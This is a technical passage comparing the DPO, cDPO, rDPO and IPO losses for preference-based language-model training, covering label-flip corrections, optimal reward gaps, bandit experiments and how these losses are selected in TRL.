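The correction does not identify which labels are wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes this point about all global corrections. It notes that rDPO, like cDPO, treats every comparison alike, and that rDPO's guarantee concerns the policy's error, not which pairs were flipped.

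### The cost in data

Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one, measured in average true reward. With n preference pairs and d policy parameters, the shortfall is of order

(1/(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n).

The error shrinks with the square root of n, as is usual for statistical estimates, so halving it takes four times as many pairs. Label flips multiply the error by the factor in front, 1/(1 − 2ε). To offset this, n must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is about 1.6 at ε = 0.1 and 25 at ε = 0.4. By this estimate, a developer who needs 10,000 clean labels would need about 16,000 if 10% of them were wrong and 250,000 if 40% were.

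rDPO avoids the bias of smoothing but has a noisier gradient. The derivatives for an A label and a B label on the same pair differ by 1 under DPO and by 1/(1 − 2ε) under rDPO. The variance of one label's gradient is therefore q(1 − q) under DPO and q(1 − q)/(1 − 2ε)² under rDPO. Under smoothing, it is q(1 − q)(1 − 2ε)².

The factors of 1.6 and 25 compare two upper bounds, so they are only a rough guide to how many votes a given pair needs. For a single pair with many votes, the ratio can be calculated exactly. At ε = 0.1, estimating a true preference of 0.7 to a given precision takes 1.7 times as many noisy votes as clean ones, and estimating a true preference of 0.9 takes 2.6 times as many. The ratio is higher for lopsided pairs because clean votes on them would vary little, so the errors add most of the variation.

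The guarantee also requires that true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that ε be known. It applies to a log-linear policy, which for a language model means training only the last layer on top of fixed features. The reference policy must produce responses varied enough to cover those features. Chowdhury and colleagues extend part of the analysis to neural networks, but acknowledge that the error there does not shrink to zero as data grows.

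### How the theorem keeps gaps finite

Chowdhury and colleagues also assume that the policy's parameters stay within a fixed distance of zero, and they assume a cap α₀ on the score that the policy gives any response before it converts scores into probabilities. The log-ratio gap compares two responses under two policies, so it combines four such scores and cannot exceed 4α₀. The reward gap m therefore cannot exceed 4βα₀.

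Without this limit, the minimiser that the theorem describes may not exist. If each pair has its own parameters and a single label, as in Fisch and colleagues' analysis of DPO, every pair has a recorded share of 0 or 1. These values are outside the range in which rDPO has an optimum, so the total loss has no lower bound. With the limit, the loss is lowest when the gap is as large as the limit allows, so the gap is finite only because of this assumption.

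Sharing parameters can help when it leads the network to pool the labels of similar pairs. The group then has a finite optimum as long as more than a fraction ε of its labels disagree with the majority. If fewer disagree, whether by chance or because ε is set too high, the group has no finite optimum, just like a single label.

The error bound also depends on this limit through a factor 1/γ, where γ is the slope of the logistic function at the largest permitted gap. This factor is about 11 for a gap of 2.2, about 101 for 4.6, and about 22,000 for 10. The number of samples required grows with the square of the factor. The theorem therefore gives a useful guarantee when something else already keeps gaps small, but it gives no reason to expect rDPO training to keep them small. Chowdhury and colleagues rely on the same limit when they argue that the loss has bounded variance. Without the factor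 1/(1 − 2ε), that variance is ε(1 − ε)m², which grows with the square of the gap m.

### The exact likelihood of the recorded labels

There is a more direct way to use the random-flip model. Under the model, the probability of recording A is (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m), and the standard statistical approach is to minimise its negative logarithm:

loss = −log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)].

Chowdhury and colleagues write down this loss but do not adopt it. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on it. The flip rate in that method varies from pair to pair, and a small auxiliary model estimates it from features such as response length.

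For a vote share q, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability of recording A equals q. Solving ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m) = q gives

σ(m*) = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε),

which is rDPO's optimum. The two losses agree on every pair for which a finite optimum exists. They differ on the rest, because the exact likelihood is bounded. At ε = 0.1 the predicted probability of any recorded label stays between 0.1 and 0.9, so the loss stays between 0.11 and 2.30. When q reaches or exceeds 0.9, this loss still favours an ever larger gap, but it levels off.

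The push from one A label is DPO's push σ(−m) multiplied by

(1 − 2ε)σ(m) / [(1 − 2ε)σ(m) + ε].

This multiplier is always below 1 and is smallest when the model strongly disagrees with the label.

| Reward gap m | Upward push, DPO | Upward push, rDPO (ε = 0.1) | Upward push, exact likelihood (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
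| 1 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The row for −3 also describes the case where the model already prefers A by 3 and the pair is mistakenly labeled B. In that case, rDPO pushes the model toward B harder than DPO does, and the exact likelihood pushes it toward B at about a quarter of DPO's strength.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, make this a formal criterion. They call a loss robust if the influence of a flipped label falls to zero as the model's reward for the truly better response grows, a property statisticians call redescending. They prove that DPO, cDPO, rDPO and IPO all lack it. The influence levels off below DPO's for cDPO and above it for rDPO. This matches the gradients, which for a flipped label and a very confident model have strength 1 under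 DPO, 0.9 under cDPO and 1.125 under rDPO when ε is 0.1. The exact likelihood is not among the five losses the paper lists, but its gradient on such a label does fall to zero.

The exact likelihood discounts a correct label as much as a flipped one when the model confidently disagrees with it, so the model is slow to correct its errors. A bounded loss of this kind cannot be convex, and training can stall on pairs that the model has ranked badly. rDPO's convex loss doesn't have this problem. Xu and colleagues partly avoid it with a warm-up phase before they alternate between training the language model and the flip model.

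### How cDPO relates to the exact likelihood

Chowdhury and colleagues also show where cDPO fits in. The logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Applied here, it gives

−log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)] ≤ −(1 − ε)log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m).

The right-hand side is the cDPO loss, so cDPO minimises an upper bound on the exact loss.

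Minimising an upper bound is a good substitute only if the bound is tight near the optimum. Here the bound and the exact loss both equal 0.69 at m = 0, but they diverge as the gap grows. With ε = 0.1, the exact loss for an A label is 0.15 at a gap of 3 and 0.11 at a gap of 10, while the bound is 0.35 and 1.00. This difference adds a penalty on large gaps that is strong enough to reverse the correction. For a recorded share of 0.66, the exact loss raises the predicted probability to 0.70, while the bound lowers it to 0.63. cDPO is therefore a poor approximation to the random-flip likelihood, though it may still help limit overfitting.

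### Is the exact likelihood biased?

Chowdhury and colleagues reject the exact likelihood and cDPO because both "introduce bias in the DPO loss". *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) repeats the derivation and also concludes that the formulation is biased and needs an unbiased replacement.

The criticism is correct about the value of the loss. If A is the true preference, the gap is 3 and ε is 0.1, the exact loss averages 0.33 over random flips, while the clean DPO loss is 0.05. But training uses the loss only to find the parameters that minimise it, and these can be correct even if the loss has the wrong value everywhere.

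If the model of the data is right, the exact likelihood recovers the true preference. Flips turn a true preference p into a recorded share of ε + (1 − 2ε)p, and the exact likelihood's optimum for that share is σ(m*) = p. Xu and colleagues state a general theorem that, with the correct flip probabilities, the loss on noisy data has the same minimiser as the original loss on clean data. cDPO does not preserve the minimiser and also fails the other test, so the criticism applies to it in both senses.

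Chowdhury and colleagues give a second reason, that flips change the log-odds of preferring A. This is also true, but the exact likelihood already accounts for it. If the true probability of preferring A is 0.70 and the flip rate is 0.1, the log-odds should be 0.66 for the recorded votes and 0.85 for the true preference. The exact likelihood fits the votes at 0.66 and keeps the model's reward gap at 0.85.

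Unbiasedness gives rDPO one advantage over the exact likelihood. With unlimited data, rDPO's average loss equals the clean DPO loss at every parameter setting, so the two have the same minimiser even if the network cannot represent the true preferences. The exact likelihood has that guarantee only if the network can represent them. When it can, the likelihood is preferable by standard statistical theory, because its estimates are the most precise in large samples.

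Both methods depend on the flip rate. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* notes that rDPO's error bound requires a known rate, and that the method of Xu and colleagues recovers the right policy only when its model of the flip probabilities is correct. For a pair with one label, neither loss reaches its minimum at a finite reward gap. The gradient of the exact likelihood fades as the gap grows, while rDPO's gradient keeps widening the gap.

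## Bounded preferences in IPO

cDPO and rDPO keep the DPO loss and change how it treats each label. Identity preference optimization (IPO) instead changes what training should maximise, from Bradley–Terry rewards to the preference probability itself.

### One objective for DPO and IPO

Azar and colleagues derive IPO from a general objective that also covers DPO. Fix a prompt, and let μ be the sampling policy, the distribution that produced the responses annotators compared. Write p(y ≻ y′) for the population vote share of response y against response y′. The trained policy π produces y, the sampling policy produces an opponent y′, and training should maximise

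E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

This objective is called ΨPO. The function Ψ (psi) assigns a value to each preference probability and can be any non-decreasing function. The coefficient τ has the same role as β in DPO.

This is the RLHF objective with a different reward, namely the average of Ψ over a response's opponents. Its solution therefore has the same form:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(g(y)/τ), where g(y) is the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) over opponents y′ drawn from μ.

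If Ψ is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the objective is the same one that RLHF and DPO share. The log-odds of y beating y′ are then r(y) − r(y′), and averaging over opponents y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant that does not affect the policy.

IPO sets Ψ to the identity function, Ψ(p) = p. The reward g(y) is then the average win rate of y, the probability that an annotator prefers it to a response drawn from the sampling policy. For the necklace pair, A's advantage over B is 0.85 under the log-odds and 0.7 under the identity. For a vote of 99 to 1 the values are 4.60 and 0.99, and for a unanimous vote they are infinity and 1.

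The identity mapping gives every vote equal weight. Raising a preference probability from one half to two thirds increases the mapped value by 0.17, and raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 increases it by 0.01, whereas the log-odds increase by almost the same amount in both cases.

### Why a bounded Ψ keeps the penalty effective

Azar and colleagues illustrate the difference with two possible responses, A and B, where every annotator prefers A. The reference policy and the sampling policy both give each response a probability of one half. Half of A's comparisons are with itself, and each counts as half a win. The other half are with B, and each counts as a full win, so A's average win rate is 3/4 and B's is 1/4.

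Always producing A would raise the model's win rate from 1/2 to 3/4, a gain of 0.25, but would also incur a KL penalty of τ · log 2, or about 0.69τ. At τ = 1 the penalty exceeds the gain, so the change lowers the objective. If the objective used the log-odds instead of the win rate, the gain would be infinite and would outweigh any finite penalty.

IPO's optimal policy gives A a probability of σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.993 at τ = 0.1, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.51 at τ = 10. DPO's optimum is 1 at every τ. IPO's optimum never gives B zero probability, because the slope of the KL penalty becomes infinite as B's probability approaches zero, while the slope of the win rate stays finite.

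The argument holds for any bounded Ψ. Azar and colleagues choose the identity as a particularly natural example. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) explains IPO in the same way.

Average win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the log-ratio gap h between two responses cannot exceed 1/τ at IPO's optimum, whatever the data. This limit is loose when τ is small. At τ = 0.1 it is 10, so training can still multiply the reference odds by up to about 22,000.

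### From win rates to single choices

Write w(y) for the average win rate of y. Taking logarithms of the optimal policy for two responses gives

h*(y, y′) = (w(y) − w(y′)) / τ.

A developer who knew every win rate could train the policy by minimising the squared difference between its gap and this target. But measuring a win rate takes many comparisons for each response, and a dataset usually has one recorded choice per pair. Azar and colleagues replace the difference in win rates with I, which is 1 if the annotator chose y and 0 if the annotator chose y′. The loss becomes

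(h(y, y′) − I/τ)².

The variable I appears at first to be the wrong target. For a single pair, it averages to the vote share p(y ≻ y′), which generally differs from the difference in win rates, w(y) − w(y′). If A and B are the only responses and A wins 70% of the votes, I averages to 0.7, but the win rates differ by only 0.2.

The two losses nevertheless have the same minimum, provided that y and y′ are independent draws from the same sampling policy. The gap h is a difference of two terms, s(y) − s(y′), where s(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). When the square is multiplied out, the label matters only through the product h · I. Averaged over opponents, s(y) · I becomes s(y) · w(y), and s(y′) · I becomes s(y′) · (1 − w(y′)). Since y and y′ have the same distribution, subtracting one from the other leaves the average of

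s(y) · (2w(y) − 1).

The product of h and the difference in win rates has exactly the same average, because the mean win rate across all responses is one half. Each response's term therefore collects the results of all its comparisons, and training needs only the individual choices. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) point out in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that this equality depends on IPO's particular reward and doesn't hold for rewards in general.

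One more use of symmetry simplifies the loss. Each recorded choice supplies two examples, one with the winner listed first and I = 1, and one with the loser first and I = 0. If h is the gap in the winner's favour, the gap in the second example is −h. The average of the two losses is

½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²).

The last term is a constant, so the IPO loss for one label is

loss = (h − 1/(2τ))².

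Using both orders also reduces the variance of the loss.

### The target for one pair

Multiplying the loss by τ and expanding the square makes it easier to interpret. For a label that names A, with h now the gap in A's favour, this gives −h + τh² plus a constant. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses an equivalent form in its code. The label affects only the first term, which pushes the gap up with strength 1 if the label names A and down with strength 1 if it names B, however large the gap is. The second term is the same for both labels and pulls the gap back towards zero with strength 2τh.

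If a share q of the labels name A, their average push is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. The gap stops moving when 2τh equals this push, so the optimum for a pair considered alone is

h* = (2q − 1) / (2τ).

The necklace pair has a net push of 0.4, which gives a gap of 2 at τ = 0.1.

| Vote share q | IPO's log-ratio gap h* (τ = 0.1) | Factor on the reference odds (τ = 0.1) | Factor on the reference odds (τ = 1) |
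|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 4.0 | 55 | 1.49 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 134 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 148 | 1.65 |

The gap h is linear in A's vote share q, so ten extra percentage points add 0.1/τ to it whatever the starting share. With β = τ, the reward gap m = βh equals q − ½. The vote share is therefore ½ + m, not σ(m) as it would be if m were a Bradley–Terry reward difference. For the necklace pair, m is 0.2, so the vote share is 0.7, whereas σ(0.2) would give 0.55.

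IPO makes no assumption about errors. It counts three dissenting votes out of ten as three people who prefer B, whether those annotators had different tastes or clicked the wrong button. If errors reverse a tenth of the votes and lower A's recorded share from 0.70 to 0.66, the gap at τ = 0.1 falls from 2 to 1.6. A developer who knows the flip rate can undo this reduction with Chowdhury and colleagues' correction.

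When each pair has many votes, IPO makes the gap proportional to the degree of agreement. Training on all ten necklace votes is equivalent to training on a single target of (2q − 1)/(2τ), because the two squared losses differ only by a constant. *VPO* (2024) applies this idea by estimating the preference probability from the vote counts and making the margin proportional to the strength of the preference, up to the same maximum.

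When the dataset has only one label per pair, the target gap is no longer proportional to the vote margin. Every recorded winner has a target of 1/(2τ), so at τ = 0.1 a pair recorded as "A beat B" has a target of 5 whether the full vote would have been ten to zero or seven to three. For the necklace pair, that is two and a half times the gap its votes support. The target is also 5 if the label is the majority vote, and it is −5 if the label comes from one of the three dissenters. The target is always finite, but IPO cannot distinguish a contested pair from a unanimous one.

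The squared loss also holds gaps near their targets more firmly than cDPO does. Once a gap passes cDPO's cap, a label pulls it back with strength less than ε. Under IPO the pull keeps growing, and at twice the target it is as strong as the push at the start of training. The drawback is that a wrong label's push also grows without limit as the model becomes more confident. If the model already prefers A with a gap of 5 at τ = 0.1, a mistaken B label pushes the gap down with strength 2, compared with 1 at the start of training.

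### When a response has several opponents

When A and B are the only possible responses, the formula for a pair considered alone gives the same gap as the full optimum, (w(A) − w(B))/τ. If the sampling policy draws them equally often, A's win rate is ¼ + q/2 and B's is ¼ + (1 − q)/2. The difference is q − ½, so the gap is (2q − 1)/(2τ), as in the single-pair formula. Unequal sampling changes both win rates but not their difference.

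With three or more responses, the two formulas can differ. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, with one label for each pair. Each pair has a target gap of 1/(2τ), but no policy can meet all three targets, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. The closest fit has gaps of 1/(3τ) between neighbours and 2/(3τ) between A and C. These gaps equal the differences between the average win rates of A, B and C (5/6, 1/2 and 1/6), divided by τ.

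*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives IPO's full optimum for any finite set of responses and any sampling policy that gives all of them some probability. IPO multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of its average win rate against sampled responses divided by τ, then rescales. The developer's choice of which responses to sample therefore affects the trained model's preferences.

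Preference datasets often have only two responses for each prompt. In that case, the pair formula gives the gap that minimizes the loss on that prompt, although training on other prompts can still change the gap because they share the network's parameters.

### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested IPO on bandit problems, which have no prompt and only a few possible actions. The first was the three-action simulation in which DPO converged on the top-ranked action at every penalty strength. Its dataset ranked A first and C last. They trained the policy with an ordinary gradient method on batches of nine labels drawn with replacement.

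IPO stayed close to the reference policy when τ was large and moved towards the top action as τ fell. With a uniform reference policy, the win-rate formula gives the top action a probability of 96% at τ = 0.1, 45% at τ = 1 and 34% at τ = 10. The experiment confirms that the penalty can remain effective in ordinary training on single labels.

The second experiment concerned an action that never wins a comparison. Azar and colleagues consider this the more common problem in practice, because a small dataset contains many responses only once. They report that DPO pushed such an action's probability to zero at every τ, while under IPO the probability depended gradually on τ. The dataset as printed cannot produce this result. It has one win for A over B and one for B over A, and it never includes C, so neither loss would change a uniform policy. A missing third comparison, in which C loses to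 B, would explain the reported behaviour. The argument doesn't depend on the experiment, since an action that loses every comparison has no finite optimum under DPO.

The third experiment had four actions with known preference probabilities, some of them in a cycle.

| Action | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4975 |
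| 2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.3775 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.6875 |

At τ = 0.1, IPO favoured action 4, which beats each of the others three times in four. DPO reportedly favoured action 1, which Azar and colleagues attribute to action 1's 0.99 win rate over action 2. They also report that DPO's policy did not stay near the uniform reference policy as τ rose.

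Neither DPO result follows from the probabilities in the table if all pairs are equally common. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to such data always gives the highest reward to the action with the highest average win rate, which is action 4. Averaging the log-odds also puts action 4 ahead, by 0.82 to 0.60. Since no preference here is certain, DPO's exact optimum returns to the reference policy as τ grows. The reported behaviour could instead come from training on a few sampled choices, which can make a pair look unanimous.

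In the same table, IPO's two formulas give gaps of opposite sign for actions 1 and 3. Action 1 beats action 3 only 25% of the time, so the pair formula gives it a gap of −2.5 against action 3 at τ = 0.1. The full optimum gives +0.6, because action 1 beats action 2 almost every time, which raises its average win rate above action 3's. If the sampling policy drew action 2 only 10% of the time and each of the others 30%, the average win rates would be 0.399 for action 1 and 0.475 for action 3, and IPO would rank action 3 higher.

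Azar and colleagues conclude that these small experiments are enough to prove that IPO suits sampled preferences better than DPO does, though they leave tests on language models to future work. The first experiment supports the narrower claim that τ controls IPO's distance from the reference policy. Whether staying closer to the reference makes a policy better depends on how good the reference is, which the bandit experiments were not designed to measure.

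### What a fixed gap does to the ranking

IPO's target is relative to the reference policy. When a label's loss reaches zero, the trained model satisfies

log(π(winner)/π(loser)) = log(π_ref(winner)/π_ref(loser)) + 1/(2τ).

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves that perfect IPO training can leave the loser more probable than the winner. This happens whenever the reference policy's log-ratio of winner to loser is below −1/(2τ). Suppose the reference policy makes the loser 1,000 times as likely as the winner. At τ = 0.1, perfect training multiplies the winner's odds relative to the loser by 148, so the loser is still almost seven times as likely.

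Long responses easily reach ratios of this size. If the reference policy gave every word in the necklace responses a probability of one half, the 356-word response would start out 2³⁰³ times less likely than the 53-word one. Even if every annotator voted for the long response, training with any ordinary value of τ could not make it the more probable one.

Chen and colleagues measured how often fourteen open models gave a higher probability to the response that annotators preferred. On the test set of the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless data, the rate was between 45.5% and 46.7%. After adjusting for length, it was between 49.5% and 52.9%, which is close to chance, so a reference policy often disagrees with the label. They also trained models with DPO. In one with 2.8 billion parameters, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked training pairs had been corrected when validation loss was lowest. They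 did not run the same test with IPO.

A smaller τ widens the margin, but it also weakens the penalty on every other pair. Chen and colleagues suggest a margin that depends on each pair's reference log-ratio. Such a margin could correct every ranking, but only by allowing the largest departures from the reference policy on the pairs where that policy disagrees most with the label. They don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their DPO runs, ranking accuracy and the win rate of the model's outputs rose together while the model stayed near its reference policy, but later moved in opposite directions.

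A relative target can also overshoot. If the reference policy already favours A by 7 to 3, matching the population, IPO at τ = 1 still multiplies the odds by 1.22, raising them from 2.33 to 2.85. For a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO, Hu and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any loss that improves the policy on prompts where the reference is poor must make it worse on prompts where the reference already matches human preferences.

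They also show that IPO, with one label per pair, still moves from the reference policy at large τ to a single most-preferred response at small τ, without approaching the population's mix of preferences. In a simulation with target probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a τ of 0.00001, both DPO and IPO put all their probability on the first response.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio of two responses' probabilities. Azar and colleagues themselves give an example in which annotators compare only two of three possible responses, and infinitely many policies minimise the loss. Their proof of a unique optimum requires the sampling policy to cover every response that the reference policy can produce, but no dataset covers every response a language model can produce.

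### Online IPO

Calandriello and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing new pairs from the current policy throughout training. A separate preference model estimates the probability p that an annotator would prefer the first response, and the loss weights the two possible labels by p and 1 − p. The target for each pair is therefore (2p − 1)/(2τ), which reflects a split vote if the preference model predicts one. They prove that the resulting optimum is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat when each is subject to its own KL penalty.

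Calandriello and colleagues compared online IPO with online DPO and ordinary reinforcement learning by training a 770-million-parameter model to summarise articles, with PaLM 2, another language model, as the judge. Online IPO's summaries won 60.8% of comparisons against online DPO's and 79.1% against those from reinforcement learning. The IPO and DPO losses behaved similarly at small values of τ. At larger values, IPO's score against the reinforcement-learning model fell much faster than DPO's, which they attribute to IPO's stronger regularisation.

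## The same split pair under each loss

With τ = β, all four losses are functions of the reward gap m, so one example can show how they differ. Chowdhury and colleagues write the IPO loss as (m − ½)² when the label is A. This is the earlier form, (h − 1/(2τ))², multiplied by τ², so it has the same minimum.

With all ten necklace votes in the dataset and ε = 0.1, the upward and downward pushes on the gap balance as follows:

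| Loss | Gap where the pushes balance | Push from each A label | Push from each B label | Total on each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2.1 |
| cDPO | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 1.68 |
| rDPO | 1.10 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 2.625 |
| IPO | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 4.2 |

Only the ratio within each row matters, because multiplying a loss by a constant changes the pushes but not the balance point. For three B labels to balance seven A labels, each B label has to push 7/3 times as hard as each A label.

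The same ε has opposite effects in cDPO and rDPO. cDPO subtracts 0.1 from both of DPO's pushes. This removes a larger proportion of the weaker push, so the ratio of the stronger push to the weaker one reaches 7/3 at a smaller gap. rDPO adds 0.125 to both pushes, which brings the ratio closer to 1, so the gap has to grow further to reach 7/3.

### Optimal gaps from an even split to unanimity

The formulas derived for each loss give these optimal reward gaps at ε = 0.1 and τ = β:

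| Vote share q | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 1.10 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.05 | 1.95 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.52 | +∞ | 0.4 |
| 1 | +∞ | 2.20 | none | 0.5 |

Vote shares below one half give the same gaps with the sign reversed. Every loss favours the response with more votes. At vote shares from 0.6 to 0.9, rDPO has the largest gap, followed by DPO, cDPO and IPO.

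cDPO multiplies the distance from an even split by 1 − 2ε and rDPO divides by it, so the two adjustments are exact inverses. Under the random-flip model, cDPO's adjustment treats the votes as true preferences and converts them to the split a noisy panel would be expected to record, while rDPO's treats the votes as noisy and recovers the true preferences. The resulting gaps move further apart as ε rises. At ε = 0.2, the gap for the necklace pair is 0.49 under cDPO and 1.61 under rDPO.

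With all ten votes, rDPO is the only one of the four that overshoots the 0.85 that a seven-to-three split in taste supports.

### What the gaps mean for the model's output

Training multiplies the reference policy's odds of producing A rather than B by e^(m/β). At β = 0.1, this factor is e^(10m), so modest differences in m produce very large differences between policies.

| Loss | Factor on the odds of A over B (β = 0.1) | How often B appears, if the reference odds are even |
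|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4,800 | 1 time in 4,800 |
| cDPO | 760 | 1 time in 760 |
| rDPO | 59,000 | 1 time in 59,000 |
| IPO | 7.4 | 1 time in 8 |

The last column counts only cases where the model produces one of these two responses. Under DPO, cDPO and rDPO, the model almost never produces the response that three in ten annotators preferred. Under IPO, it produces that response in a noticeable minority of cases, but still well below 30%.

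Each of the four losses can reproduce the seven-to-three split at a suitable β. With even reference odds, DPO does so at β = 1, cDPO at β = 0.78, rDPO at β = 1.30 and IPO at τ = 0.24. Comparing the losses at a single β therefore mixes the effect of the loss with the effect of the penalty strength.

### How much of the difference is a change of β?

For vote shares near one half, the log-odds are almost a straight line, log(q/(1 − q)) ≈ 4(q − ½). The optimal gaps are then approximately

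- DPO: 4(q − ½)
- cDPO: 4(1 − 2ε)(q − ½), or 3.2(q − ½) at ε = 0.1
- rDPO: 4(q − ½)/(1 − 2ε), or 5(q − ½) at ε = 0.1
- IPO: q − ½, which is exact.

All four are multiples of the same quantity. Since the log-ratio gap is h = m/β, DPO can approximate the other three on closely contested pairs with a different β. That β is 1.25 times cDPO's, 0.8 times rDPO's, or four times IPO's τ.

At q = 0.6, DPO with a different β closely matches cDPO, rDPO and IPO. cDPO with β = 0.1 multiplies the reference odds by 25, and DPO with β = 0.125 multiplies them by 26. rDPO with β = 0.1 multiplies them by 165, and DPO with β = 0.08 multiplies them by 159. IPO with τ = 0.1 and DPO with β = 0.4 both multiply them by about 2.7.

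A developer who switches from DPO to IPO and keeps the same value of β therefore makes the penalty about four times as strong on close pairs. This may partly explain why Calandriello and colleagues found that IPO's performance fell faster than DPO's as they increased τ. A fairer test of IPO at τ = 0.1 would compare it with DPO at both β = 0.1 and β = 0.4. Similarly, if cDPO beats DPO at β = 0.1 on a dataset of mostly close pairs, DPO might have done as well with a slightly larger β.

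The imitation fails for lopsided votes. For each loss, the next table takes the value of β that reproduces the seven-to-three split and applies it to other vote shares. The entries are the trained model's odds of A over B when the reference odds are even.

| Vote share q | DPO (β = 1) | cDPO (β = 0.78) | rDPO (β = 1.30) | IPO (τ = 0.24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.48 | 1.53 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
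| 0.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 6.9 | +∞ | 5.4 |
| 1 | +∞ | 16.6 | none | 8.3 |

The columns differ by only a few per cent at q = 0.6 but differ widely at q = 1. In this example, DPO matches the population's odds at every vote share because the reference odds are even and, with β = 1, its optimum adds exactly the log-odds of the vote to the reference log-odds. cDPO and IPO give near-unanimous pairs less weight than DPO does, and rDPO gives them more.

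The ratio of the gap at q = 0.6 to the gap at q = 0.9 measures this difference independently of β, which cancels. It is 0.18 for DPO, 0.21 for cDPO and 0.25 for IPO. For rDPO, the gap becomes infinite as q approaches 0.9, so the ratio falls to zero. A higher ratio means that close pairs move the policy more relative to pairs on which annotators almost all agree. Even IPO, whose gap is linear in q, moves the policy four times as far on the 90% pair as on the 60% pair.

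The choice of loss therefore matters most for pairs with near-unanimous votes. If every pair in a dataset had a recorded vote share between 0.4 and 0.6, tuning β could reproduce almost every effect of switching between these losses.

### When only the majority label remains

Replacing the ten votes with the majority label, "A beat B", changes the vote share in the loss to 1 and moves every target to the bottom row of the table of gaps.

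| Loss | Gap from all ten votes | Gap from the majority label | Factor on the reference odds, all votes (β = 0.1) | Factor on the reference odds, majority label (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.85 | +∞ | 4,800 | +∞ |
| cDPO | 0.66 | 2.20 | 760 | 3.5 billion |
| rDPO | 1.10 | none | 59,000 | no limit |
| IPO | 0.20 | 0.50 | 7.4 | 148 |

Discarding the three dissenting votes makes more difference than switching from DPO to cDPO did. At β = 0.1, it multiplies cDPO's factor on the odds by 4.6 million and IPO's by twenty.

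The differences in shape also disappear, since every pair now has the same target under a given loss. Raising τ from 0.1 to 0.25 would bring IPO's log-ratio gap for the necklace pair back down to 2, but it would lower the gap for unanimous pairs just as much, as would raising ε in cDPO.

### Where cDPO and IPO coincide

Only cDPO and IPO have a finite target for a single label. This property connects the two methods, and the title of Mitchell's 2023 note on cDPO refers to a relationship with IPO.

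The targets are equal when

log((1 − ε)/ε) = ½, which gives ε = 1/(1 + e^½) ≈ 0.38.

This value doesn't depend on β as long as τ = β. At that ε, the two losses also nearly agree on split votes. For vote shares of 0.7 and 0.9, cDPO's gaps are 0.197 and 0.397, and IPO's are 0.2 and 0.4. Smoothing this heavy keeps every predicted probability between 0.38 and 0.62, where the logistic function is almost straight, so cDPO's curve nearly matches IPO's line.

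The losses have the same optimum but behave differently away from it. Suppose the model already favours A by a reward gap of 10 and is then trained on a label favouring B. Under IPO, that label pushes the gap towards B 21 times as hard as it would at the start of training. Under cDPO with ε = 0.38, it pushes only about five times as hard. If ε is read as an error rate, 0.38 would also mean that almost two labels in five are wrong, whereas IPO requires no assumption about errors.

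A developer can also match the two losses at lighter smoothing by lowering τ. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, cDPO's target log-ratio gap for one label is 22, the same as IPO's at τ = 0.023. The losses then differ on contested pairs. On the full seven-to-three vote, IPO multiplies the reference odds by about 6,600 and cDPO by 760. This difference cannot appear when the dataset has only one label per pair and the network fits each pair separately. In that case, choosing ε in cDPO has the same effect on the optimum as choosing τ in IPO.

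### Selecting the losses in TRL

Hugging Face's open-source training library, TRL, includes all of these losses. The `loss_type` and `label_smoothing` settings select among them, and `beta` sets the penalty strength, with a default of 0.1.

| Loss | `loss_type` | `label_smoothing` | `beta` |
|---|---|---|---|
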